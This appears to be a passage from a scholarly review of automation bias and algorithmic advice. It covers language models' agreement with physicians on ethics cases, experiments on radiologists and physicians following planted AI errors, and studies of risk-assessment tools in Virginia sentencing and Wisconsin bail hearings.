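*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, compared three models' yes-or-no answers with the majority view of five physicians. The researchers wrote 44 cases about patient autonomy, on matters such as confidentiality, refusal of treatment and consent for children. At first GPT-4o matched the physicians in 27 cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22, which for Gemini was no better than chance. The models agreed with one another far more than with the physicians, so a clinician who consulted all three could easily have mistaken a shared error for confirmation.

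The researchers then revised their prompts until agreement stopped improving. It reached 39 of the 44 cases for GPT-4o, 40 for Llama and 38 for Gemini, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.82. But they tested the revised prompts on the same cases they had used to revise them, so part of the gain may be specific to those cases. A revision could also give away so much that a surgeon who knew enough to write it would hardly need the answer. In one case, a teacher had brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needed surgery, though not urgently. Gemini's first answer was that the surgeon could proceed, because surgery was in her interest. When the researchers changed the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", the answer became no, because her parents had to agree.

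All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about later models. The drop in sensitivity to the order of evidence between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 shows how much can change within two years. A hospital or court that wanted to rely on a current model would have to test that model, and retest it after each update.

### Agreement with experts

Even perfect agreement with experts would not prove that a machine gives correct moral advice. In the mid-twentieth century, many American physicians thought it right to keep a cancer diagnosis from the patient. A program trained on their decisions would have recommended concealment and scored well when tested against their opinions. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret, because either the machine or the experts may be wrong.

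The choice of experts also affects the result. The Mayo panel consisted of specialists in emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, not ethicists. Its standard was a majority vote, so a case that split the five physicians three to two counted the same as a unanimous one. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that ethics committees' decisions are not objectively right, and describe their aim as reproducing the advice that committees typically give. By that standard, METHAD's 75 per cent is a modest success, but it does not establish whether the committees' advice is good.

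Agreement is still worth measuring. Some moral questions have settled answers, such as whether doctors may treat a competent adult who refuses, and a machine that gets those wrong is unfit for harder cases. A machine that gets them right may still be a bad adviser. Courts are in a slightly better position because they can check predictions of reoffending against what happens. But *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use these factual predictions to reach normative judgements about bail, sentencing and probation. Those judgements cannot be checked against events. The output of a patient preference predictor can be checked against what people say they would want, but that does not test whether the treatment is right.

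Moor's alternative was to examine the quality of a computer's reasons. In a study that Mitsuyama and colleagues describe, six ethicists did this for GPT-4, rating its responses to eight complex cases for relevance, reasoning, depth, clarity and acceptability. They found its handling of nuance and context limited. Later models may well do better. Such ratings still depend on expert opinion, but an ethicist who reads the machine's argument can be persuaded by a consideration she had overlooked. Scoring the same response against an answer key would count it as wrong.

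## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

How well people decide with a machine's advice depends on more than the machine's accuracy. Court and hospital records rarely show what a judge or physician would have decided without the advice. In an experiment, researchers can give the same case to people with and without advice, and plant errors in the advice to see who catches them.

### From aircraft to hospitals

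Much of the early research on automation bias concerned flying. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an automated aid that usually alerted them correctly when something needed their attention. The students with the aid did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they sometimes followed its instructions when their training and the gauges both showed that it was wrong.

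An aid that is usually right can therefore leave people worse off, because they stop doing what kept them accurate. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues for the view that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they already have.

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt brought this research together for medicine in *Automation Bias* (2012), a systematic review of 74 studies. In the experiments they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone would get 20 of 100 cases wrong, wrong advice on all 100 would bring the errors to about 25. The harm is much smaller than some later experiments suggest, partly because many of them compare wrong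 advice with right advice instead of with none.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias, and more than one may operate at once. The simplest is workload, since someone with too much to do has a good reason to let a machine monitor part of the task. Van Zyl's (2026) review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, reports that automation bias is more common when people must decide quickly. A judge with forty cases in a morning works under similar time pressure.

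Trust is another cause, and some of it is reasonable. If a tool has been right in the last 200 cases, it makes sense to check its advice less thoroughly in the next one. Trust becomes a bias when it exceeds what the tool's record justifies, or when the next case is unlike the earlier ones. For example, a judge may trust a risk score because it works well in ordinary fraud cases, but it may be a poor guide to a woman who forged invoices under threat.

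Some advice also takes more effort to check than other advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), people become more likely to defer to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. A judge can confirm in a minute that a worksheet records the defendant's age correctly, but she would need data on thousands of offenders, and somebody to analyse them, to check whether it gives age the right weight. The daughter of the man on the ventilator would also struggle to check a preference predictor, because nobody can ask her father whether it is right.

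Finally, people may feel less responsible for a decision that they share with a machine. Members of a group sometimes make less effort when they think someone else will do the work, and a person may treat software as another member of the group. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist who ran one of the experiments described below, suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that users are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. If so, requiring a judge to sign the court order will help only if it makes her feel accountable before she decides. Blaming her afterwards for the tool's error, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, does not help the offender she has already sentenced.

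### Radiologists and planted errors

The best-known recent experiment tested radiologists, who have a clearer standard of correctness than judges do. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis. A system presented as AI suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen which suggestions would be wrong.

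The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse on those 12.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
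| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists correctly classified, on average, between two and three of the 12 images that came with a wrong suggestion, and very experienced radiologists between five and six. Even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got more than half of these images wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high on the scale. Such errors could send a healthy woman for further tests, while following a suggestion that was too low could delay cancer treatment.

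These figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60 per cent of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40. If they would have classified only 40 per cent correctly, right suggestions added about 40 points and wrong ones took away about 20. A wrong answer also does not prove that the radiologist followed the suggestion, since she might have rejected it and chosen another wrong category.

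*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study of brain scans, included the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the very experienced. Each group was very small, so this is weak evidence that long experience protects people completely, and Dratsch's results count against that conclusion.

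Both experiments mostly concern people who followed the machine's suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of omission errors, which are harder to notice because the screen shows nothing to question. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This helps to explain the error, since many of the radiologists gave the area too little attention to form their own view, rather than examining the cancer and then deferring to the machine.

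### Physicians and language models

Language models give advice in prose, often with reasons, so a physician has more to evaluate than she would with a single category. She may also find the advice more persuasive. Studies so far have found both that people underuse good advice and that they rely too much on bad advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half had conventional reference sources, and the other half also had GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74 per cent in the first group and 76 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 92 per cent when the researchers tested it alone. Automation bias cannot explain this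 result, because a physician who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have scored far higher than most of the physicians who had access to it.

A 2025 randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether faulty AI advice misleads physicians. The researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, they put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with about 85 per cent for those who saw only correct suggestions. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was roughly twice the overall difference of 12 points. All the physicians had received training in AI, but, as Sánchez points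 out, this did not prevent the faulty advice from misleading them.

This trial, like Dratsch's, compared wrong advice with right advice. It shows that physicians did not reliably catch the errors, but not how they would have done without advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited by Liu and colleagues, also tested participants without advice. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

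Another problem with planted errors is that researchers may choose mistakes a real system would not make. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, avoided this by using a model's own errors. Each of 28 physicians received the admission records of five patients with rare blood diseases. They first gave a diagnosis without help, then saw ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1 and answered again. Finally, they read the model's reasoning and gave a third answer.

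The advice helped the less experienced physicians and made no significant difference to the specialists. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, the physicians' answers often did not improve and sometimes got worse, meaning that some physicians gave up a better answer they had already written down. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice does not always stop them from following it.

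### A hidden comparison

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran the most informative of the recent trials, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each questioned 20 simulated patients aloud, with a language model playing the patients. A separate system, also built on language models, followed each conversation and updated a list of possible diagnoses, along with questions the physician might ask. The researchers decided at random, for each case, whether the physician would see this list, and they recorded the system's advice even when the physician could not see it.

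After statistical adjustment, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the list, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. They had no access to books or search engines in either condition, so the trial probably overstates the benefit over ordinary practice. One author was affiliated with the company that makes the system.

To study overreliance, the researchers looked at consultations in which the system's leading suggestion was wrong and counted how often the physician's first diagnosis matched it. Physicians who could see the wrong suggestion matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 per cent) for physicians who could not see it. Most of the agreement would apparently have occurred without any advice, because physicians often make the same mistakes as the system. The 57 per cent figure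 alone would therefore exaggerate the automation bias.

After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about −3 to +37), so the trial is compatible with anything from no overreliance to a great deal of it. If the suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations, seeing it raised the physicians' agreement with it from 47 of 73 (64 per cent) to 73 of 89 (82 per cent), an increase of 18 points. The unadjusted increase for wrong suggestions was 16 or 17 points, so the physicians moved towards the system's suggestion by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. They did better with the system because it was right more often than not, and there is little sign that they could tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones.

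The benefit also varied with the difficulty of the case. The system improved accuracy by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and reduced it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers defined hard cases as those in which unassisted physicians had done badly. A case in which those physicians had merely been unlucky would count as hard and then show a large improvement. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore treat the finding as exploratory. They also looked for an effect of workload, a proposed cause of automation bias. The system seemed to help less when a physician had handled many consultations in the previous two hours, but this too could have been chance.

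### Experiments on legal judgement

Most laboratory studies of legal decisions recruit members of the public online and ask them to predict reoffending. Researchers often pay participants according to the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If someone does not reoffend, the outcome is 0, so a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.3² = 0.09 and one of 80 per cent scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores earn more money, so participants have a reason to report their true estimates.

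Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review two laboratory experiments from 2019. In one, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who did not, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race among defendants with a high predicted risk. An algorithm that treats two groups alike can therefore contribute to unequal decisions if people respond differently to its advice about each group.

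In the other experiment, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to compare with Dratsch's because it includes cases in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm, and because it measures how often participants changed their predictions rather than how often they were wrong. Participants may also have been reluctant to revise a prediction they had already given. Still, neither experiment supports the idea that people do whatever the computer recommends. Like the physicians with GPT-4, these participants lost accuracy by making too little use of advice that was better than their own judgement.

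Predicting reoffending is only part of sentencing. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese adults to imagine themselves as lay judges, citizens who sit with professional judges and help to decide both guilt and punishment. The participants read about a killing and learned that an experienced judge and an AI system disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. They then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

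One experiment used the case of a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. In one version he had regularly beaten her, and in the other she was tired of his chronic illness. Another used the case of a man who had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented pressure to leave the house. The researchers expected people to side with the human judge when the defendant's circumstances called for sympathy.

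| | Participants analysed | Average with mitigating circumstances | Average without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who killed her husband | 787 | 3.43 | 5.20 |
| Man who killed his mother | 860 | 3.64 | 5.98 |

The circumstances made a large difference, but which recommendation came from the judge and which from the AI made no significant difference. Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may defer equally to both. However, the judge and the AI always disagreed, so participants who ignored both would have produced the same averages as participants who gave them equal weight. A group with no advice would not have separated these explanations, because two equal and opposite recommendations could cancel out. The researchers would have needed some cases in which the judge and the AI agreed, to see whether a joint recommendation influenced participants.

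They also excluded about half of the people who completed each experiment for answering at least one question about the facts incorrectly. This makes it more likely that the remaining participants had read the case, but real lay judges include inattentive people. An earlier Japanese experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, which Watamura's team describes, does provide evidence of deference. Citizens acting as jurors in a robbery and murder case moved towards the sentences requested by both human experts and AI, and gave more weight to the human experts when they wanted a heavier sentence.

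### The arithmetic of joint accuracy

Whether human review improves on the machine depends on two things: how often the reviewer corrects the machine's errors, and how often she rejects advice that was right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the machine is right. Let *a* be the reviewer's accuracy in those cases and *c* her accuracy in the cases where the machine is wrong. Then:

joint accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

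In the main part of Dratsch's experiment, the suggestion was right in 28 of 40 cases, so *p* is 0.70. Joint accuracy is 0.70 × 0.797 + 0.30 × 0.198, or about 62 per cent, for inexperienced radiologists, and 0.70 × 0.823 + 0.30 × 0.455, or about 71 per cent, for very experienced ones. The suggestions alone were 70 per cent accurate. The following table applies these rates to 1,000 images.

| | Suggestions alone | With inexperienced radiologists | With very experienced radiologists |
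|---|---|---|---|
| Correct where the suggestion was right | 700 | 558 | 576 |
| Correct where the suggestion was wrong | 0 | 59 | 137 |
| Total correct | 700 | 617 | 713 |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected 59 errors but introduced 142 in cases where the suggestion was right. The very experienced ones corrected 137 and introduced 124. The inexperienced group would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion. The very experienced group did about one percentage point better than they would have by accepting every suggestion, but that group had only five people, so the difference could easily be chance.

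Review improves on the machine only if the errors it corrects outnumber the ones it introduces, that is, if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). For given values of *a* and *c*, the two are equal when:

*p* = *c* / (1 − *a* + *c*)

This gives about 0.49 for the inexperienced radiologists and about 0.72 for the very experienced ones. At these error rates, review by even the very experienced group would lower the accuracy of a machine that was right 80 per cent of the time. A more accurate machine leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that they might wrongly change.

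These results can't be used to predict accuracy in a hospital, because the experimenters chose the value of *p*, and *a* and *c* would probably change with it. Radiologists who used a system that was wrong once in 100 cases would have good reason to trust it more, so they would reject fewer of its right answers and also catch fewer of its wrong ones. If a reviewer follows all of the advice, *a* is 1, *c* is 0, and joint accuracy is *p*. Such purely nominal review takes a qualified person's time and gives the patient the same result as the machine alone.

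The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, which Ryberg showed to be wrong for sentencing. A reviewer who catches a few disastrous errors might be worth having even if she introduces many harmless ones and lowers overall accuracy. Hospitals and courts also need to compare the joint result with what people achieve alone, since people usually make these decisions alone now. A human and a machine together could do worse than the machine alone and still do better than the unaided human.

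In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. This second difference was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically reliable. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, whereas tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains.

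The outcome also depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. Combining them tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were more accurate, but adding people tended to make results worse when the AI was more accurate. This pattern would make sense if people need the same knowledge to recognise bad advice about a task as to do it. It is a problem for the conditional arguments for a human decision, because human checking works best where the AI is weakest, which is where a court would have least reason to use it. But these averages cover very different tasks and systems, so they cannot show that a particular judge would make a particular tool's results worse.

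### Applying the results to judges and ethics committees

Planting errors lets researchers know which advice is wrong and decide at random who sees it, so any difference between the groups must be due to the advice or to chance. But planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. The hidden comparison in Madrid suggests that a real system often makes mistakes on cases that also mislead people. Participants are therefore more likely to notice errors planted in straightforward cases than errors they would meet in practice. Errors are also more frequent in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate, and a person who expects one suggestion in three to be wrong will probably be more alert than one who has not seen a mistake for a month.

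The effect of having no real consequences is less clear. Accepting a bad suggestion in Dratsch's study did not affect any woman's treatment, so the radiologists may have checked less carefully than they would at work. But they also knew that researchers were studying them and had no waiting room full of patients, which may have made them more careful. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

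Another problem with the legal experiments is that their participants were not judges. Judges have training, a professional reputation and years of experience with defendants, so they might be better at recognising bad advice. They might also be more attached to their own opinions, or more willing to save time by accepting advice from a tool their court has approved. The radiology studies give some reason to expect experience to reduce automation bias, but radiologists can later find out whether a suspicious image was cancer. Judges seldom get such feedback, so their experience may teach them much less about when to distrust a score. Studies of real courts, which examine how judges respond in practice, find that they frequently override the advice.

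The results transfer least well to clinical ethics. All the medical experiments had an agreed answer, so researchers could tell when people had given the advice too much weight. The case of the man on the ventilator has no such answer. Researchers could give several ethics committees the same case, with a recommendation to continue treatment for half of them and to withdraw it for the other half, and compare their conclusions. That would measure the machine's influence, but the influence might be legitimate, because a committee should change its mind if the software's output includes a good reason to do so.

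Committees also decide as a group, and none of these medical experiments tested group decisions. Several members might catch an error that one person would miss. But each member might also assume that somebody else had checked the machine's output, leaving responsibility even more diffuse than it is for a judge who sits alone.

An experiment could test for automation bias in a committee by planting a factual error instead of a debatable recommendation. For example, the software's summary might state that the patient left no written instructions, when the file contains his letter refusing long-term ventilation. If committees with the faulty summary overlooked the letter more often than committees with no summary, they would have made an omission error, whatever their members believed about the value of another month of life.

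## What happened when judges were given algorithmic advice

Virginia was one of the first American states to give judges algorithmic advice on sentencing. Its sentencing commission keeps a record of every felony sentence, so researchers can compare the algorithm's recommendation with the judge's decision.

### The box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal Judicature, the state turned to risk assessment to keep these longer terms from overwhelming the prison system. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The new sentencing commission studied 1,500 past offenders, piloted a points worksheet in six judicial circuits, and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002.

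*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the worksheet and how its result reaches the judge. Its items covered the current offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status, until a revision in 2013 removed the social and economic ones. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. If the woman convicted of fraud scores below the cut-off, the official completing the form ticks a cover-sheet box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". If the guidelines call for prison, the alternative is probation or a shorter term in jail; if they call for jail, it is probation or another sentence without custody. The judge can find her score on a later page, but it only ranks her against other offenders, and the form does not give the probability that she will reoffend.

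A judge can easily ignore the box. Virginia judges must give written reasons when they sentence outside the guidelines, but a tick only adds diversion to the sentences that comply with them. A judge who sends the woman to prison for the usual term has still complied and does not have to give reasons.

The advice was also weak. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.579 for the worksheet, close to the bottom of the range for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac think this is mainly because the worksheet covers only low-level, nonviolent offenders, who resemble one another. A machine-learning model they built from many more facts reached only 0.591.

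### Two comparisons that seem to conflict

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded in the American Economic Journal that judges had changed their sentences in response to the worksheet, but they detected no resulting gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the working paper, they explain how they reached these findings.

A comparison of offenders who scored just above and just below the cut-off shows that the recommendation affected sentencing. The two groups were much alike, except that only one got the recommendation. Offenders who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

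The other comparison covered all eligible offenders before and after July 2002, with offenders the worksheet did not cover as a control group to account for changes that would have happened anyway. In this comparison, the worksheet had no effect on the average sentence or the share of offenders incarcerated. It also did not reduce the share convicted of a new felony within three years.

Both results can be true because the comparison at the cut-off measures only the gap between people with a tick and people without one. A gap of 6 points can open if judges become 3 points more lenient towards the first group and 3 points harsher towards the second, which leaves the prisons as full as before. In fact, sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. The legislature wanted a tool that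 would only reduce punishment, but judges apparently read a blank box as advice against leniency.

### How often judges followed the advice

Judges diverted 44 per cent of the offenders recommended for diversion and 16 per cent of the others. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, found that the strictest judges diverted only about 20 per cent of low-risk offenders, while the most lenient diverted almost 70 per cent.

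Some of these overrides involved no disagreement with the worksheet. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, an advocacy group, some judges reported that no diversion programme, such as drug treatment, was available, and others said nobody had trained them to use the tool.

In many cases the judge was not the main decision-maker either. Only about 12 per cent of Virginia's felony convictions came from trials. The rest came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecution and defence had agreed on before the judge saw the case. The judge could reject such an agreement but then had to pass the case to another judge. The worksheet was available during these negotiations, so the prosecutor, not the judge, may often have accepted or rejected its advice. About 30 per cent of the offenders who seemed eligible had no worksheet, and commission staff said this was more common when the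 lawyers had already settled the sentence. The judge's review of a settled sentence could be nominal even though she was deferring to the lawyers and not to a machine.

The worksheet's influence also appeared to fade over time. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia judges always or almost always considered its results, and 38 per cent relied primarily on their own experience. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics". If judges became more deferential with habit, the worksheet's influence should have grown.

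### Young defendants and Black defendants

Youth raises a defendant's risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy, because young people are more impulsive and seem less to blame. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted. After judges began receiving the worksheet, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

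*Assessing Risk* describes a theory of punishment that helps explain this. Under Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism", what an offender deserves sets an upper limit on the sentence, and within that limit a court may consider the risk of reoffending. A judge who thinks a man of 20 is less culpable than a man of 40 will set a lower limit for the younger man, however dangerous he may be, so his short sentence doesn't show that the judge underestimated his risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' errors because they overlooked aims such as matching the sentence to culpability.

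The researchers also checked whether judges departed from the advice because they knew more about the risk. They built a second risk score from other recorded facts, but it did not help predict the departures. This suggests that mercy or bias mattered more than better forecasting, although a score built from records cannot include what a judge noticed in court.

The same discretion worked against Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix compares defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. Sentences were about 23 per cent shorter for defendants under 23 and 12 per cent shorter for women, but about 12 per cent longer for Black defendants.

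White defendants were also 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating from the worksheet than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration and unemployment accounted for much of that gap. The racial difference in sentences across the state did not detectably change when courts adopted the tool, probably because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, but the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate increase. In the courts where the recommendation had the most influence, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 per cent relative to White defendants' sentences.

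Protecting the young is a reason to defend the judge's final decision, but that decision also left room for this disparity. Following the algorithm in every case would not have been a simple remedy, because in some of the simulations it also widened the racial gap.

### A more favourable study from Tulane

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) announces a study, led by the management scientist Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. The tool, which the announcement calls AI, is evidently the state's points worksheet. Its recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Jail terms were nearly a month shorter on average. But judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black offenders, who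 were 6 per cent less likely to get probation than similar White offenders and received jail terms averaging a month longer.

The announcement, dated 24 January 2024, does not name the underlying paper or describe its method, so explaining why the two studies differ requires some inference. They probably differ because they compared different people. Tulane's figures cover offenders rated low-risk on the worksheet, while Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no effect covers everyone who was eligible, including people with a blank box. Stevenson and Doleac also found a benefit for offenders just below the cut-off, but harsher sentences for others cancelled it out. Ho may therefore be right that the recommendation helped those who received it. His broader statement that following it reduces incarceration describes what judges would achieve by complying rather than the actual effect of adopting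 the tool.

The two studies also addressed different questions about race. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the racial gap widened when the tool was introduced, whereas Ho looked at whether judges applied the recommendation equally. Judges' use of a new tool can reflect an old disparity that the tool did not cause. Their findings may also conflict. Ho found the unequal treatment among offenders recommended for leniency, but in the 2019 working paper, the gap in diversion was clear only among those without that recommendation.

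Ho's most striking result concerns reoffending. When judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment, about 14 per cent of the offenders reoffended. When judges rejected it and chose incarceration, 25.71 per cent did. This seems to show that the overrides were mistakes, but nobody saw how the incarcerated offenders would have behaved on probation, which is the selective labels problem again. At least three explanations fit the same figures. (The numbers in the middle column are invented, because they are the ones nobody can observe.)

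| Possible explanation | Reoffending if the judge had followed the advice | Reoffending after incarceration | Effect of the overrides on crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges picked out riskier people, and incarceration did not change them | 25.71% | 25.71% | None |
| Judges picked out riskier people, and incarceration reduced their offending | 35% | 25.71% | Prevented crimes |
| Judges picked people no riskier than the rest, and incarceration made them worse | 14% | 25.71% | Caused crimes |

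Stevenson and Doleac found some evidence on which is true, but it is mixed. Using the cut-off again, they found that incarceration reduced new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing, which is evidence against the last row. Part of that reduction must come from the time people spent locked up, unable to offend outside. Their second risk score did not predict departures from the advice, which is evidence against the idea that judges were picking out riskier people, unless the judges relied on something missing from the records. Even if the last row were correct, it would show only that the overrides failed to prevent crime, which may not have been the judges' aim.

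### A different decision: bail

Bail judges do not have to weigh what a defendant deserves, so results from bail hearings may not apply to sentencing.

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions, with release without a secured money bond as the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. According to Stevenson and Doleac's policy brief, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by 4, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years release rates had fallen below their level before the reform. The median judge rejected the default about two-thirds of the time. New Jersey's jail population, by contrast, dropped sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac point out that governors who supported reform appointed the judges there. New Jersey also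 changed much else about its bail system at the same time, so the drop is weak evidence of the tool's own effect.

Such before-and-after comparisons have weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

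A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives much better evidence. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to compare the judge alone, the judge with advice, and the algorithm alone. The judge could release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or impose cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment used age and criminal history to score the risk that the person would miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turned the scores into a recommendation. The researchers had a recommendation for every hearing but randomised whether the judge saw it, as in the Madrid trial with family physicians.

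| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Agreed when the tool recommended a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Agreed when the tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreed overall | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Imposed cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5 per cent of cases when shown its advice and in 69.9 per cent when not shown it, so the advice accounts for only 5.6 percentage points of the agreement, with a standard error of 2. The advice also barely changed the total amount of cash bail. As in Virginia, it seems to have changed who received the harsher decision more than how many people received it.

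### Measuring errors that nobody can see

To find out whether the advice improved decisions, the researchers had to count mistaken releases and needless uses of cash bail. But no record shows which people given cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond, an example of the selective labels problem.

Randomisation makes it possible to compare the hidden errors without observing them. Because chance determined which hearings came with advice, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Call this unknown share *B*. In each group:

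needless cash bail = *B* − share released who behaved well

Since *B* is the same in both groups, it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

increase in needless cash bail with advice = share released who behaved well without advice − share released who behaved well with advice

Suppose 62 in every 100 arrestees got a signature bond and behaved well when the judge had no advice, and 60 in 100 did when she had it. The advice must then have led to two more needless demands for cash per 100 hearings, although nobody could identify the two people. The method assumes that the advice affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, hearing their scores from the judge changed how people behaved.

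Ben-Michael and colleagues found that algorithmic advice did not significantly reduce the judge's overall error rate. Even good advice could not have helped much, because the judge agreed with the algorithm in only about one more case in 18 when given its advice.

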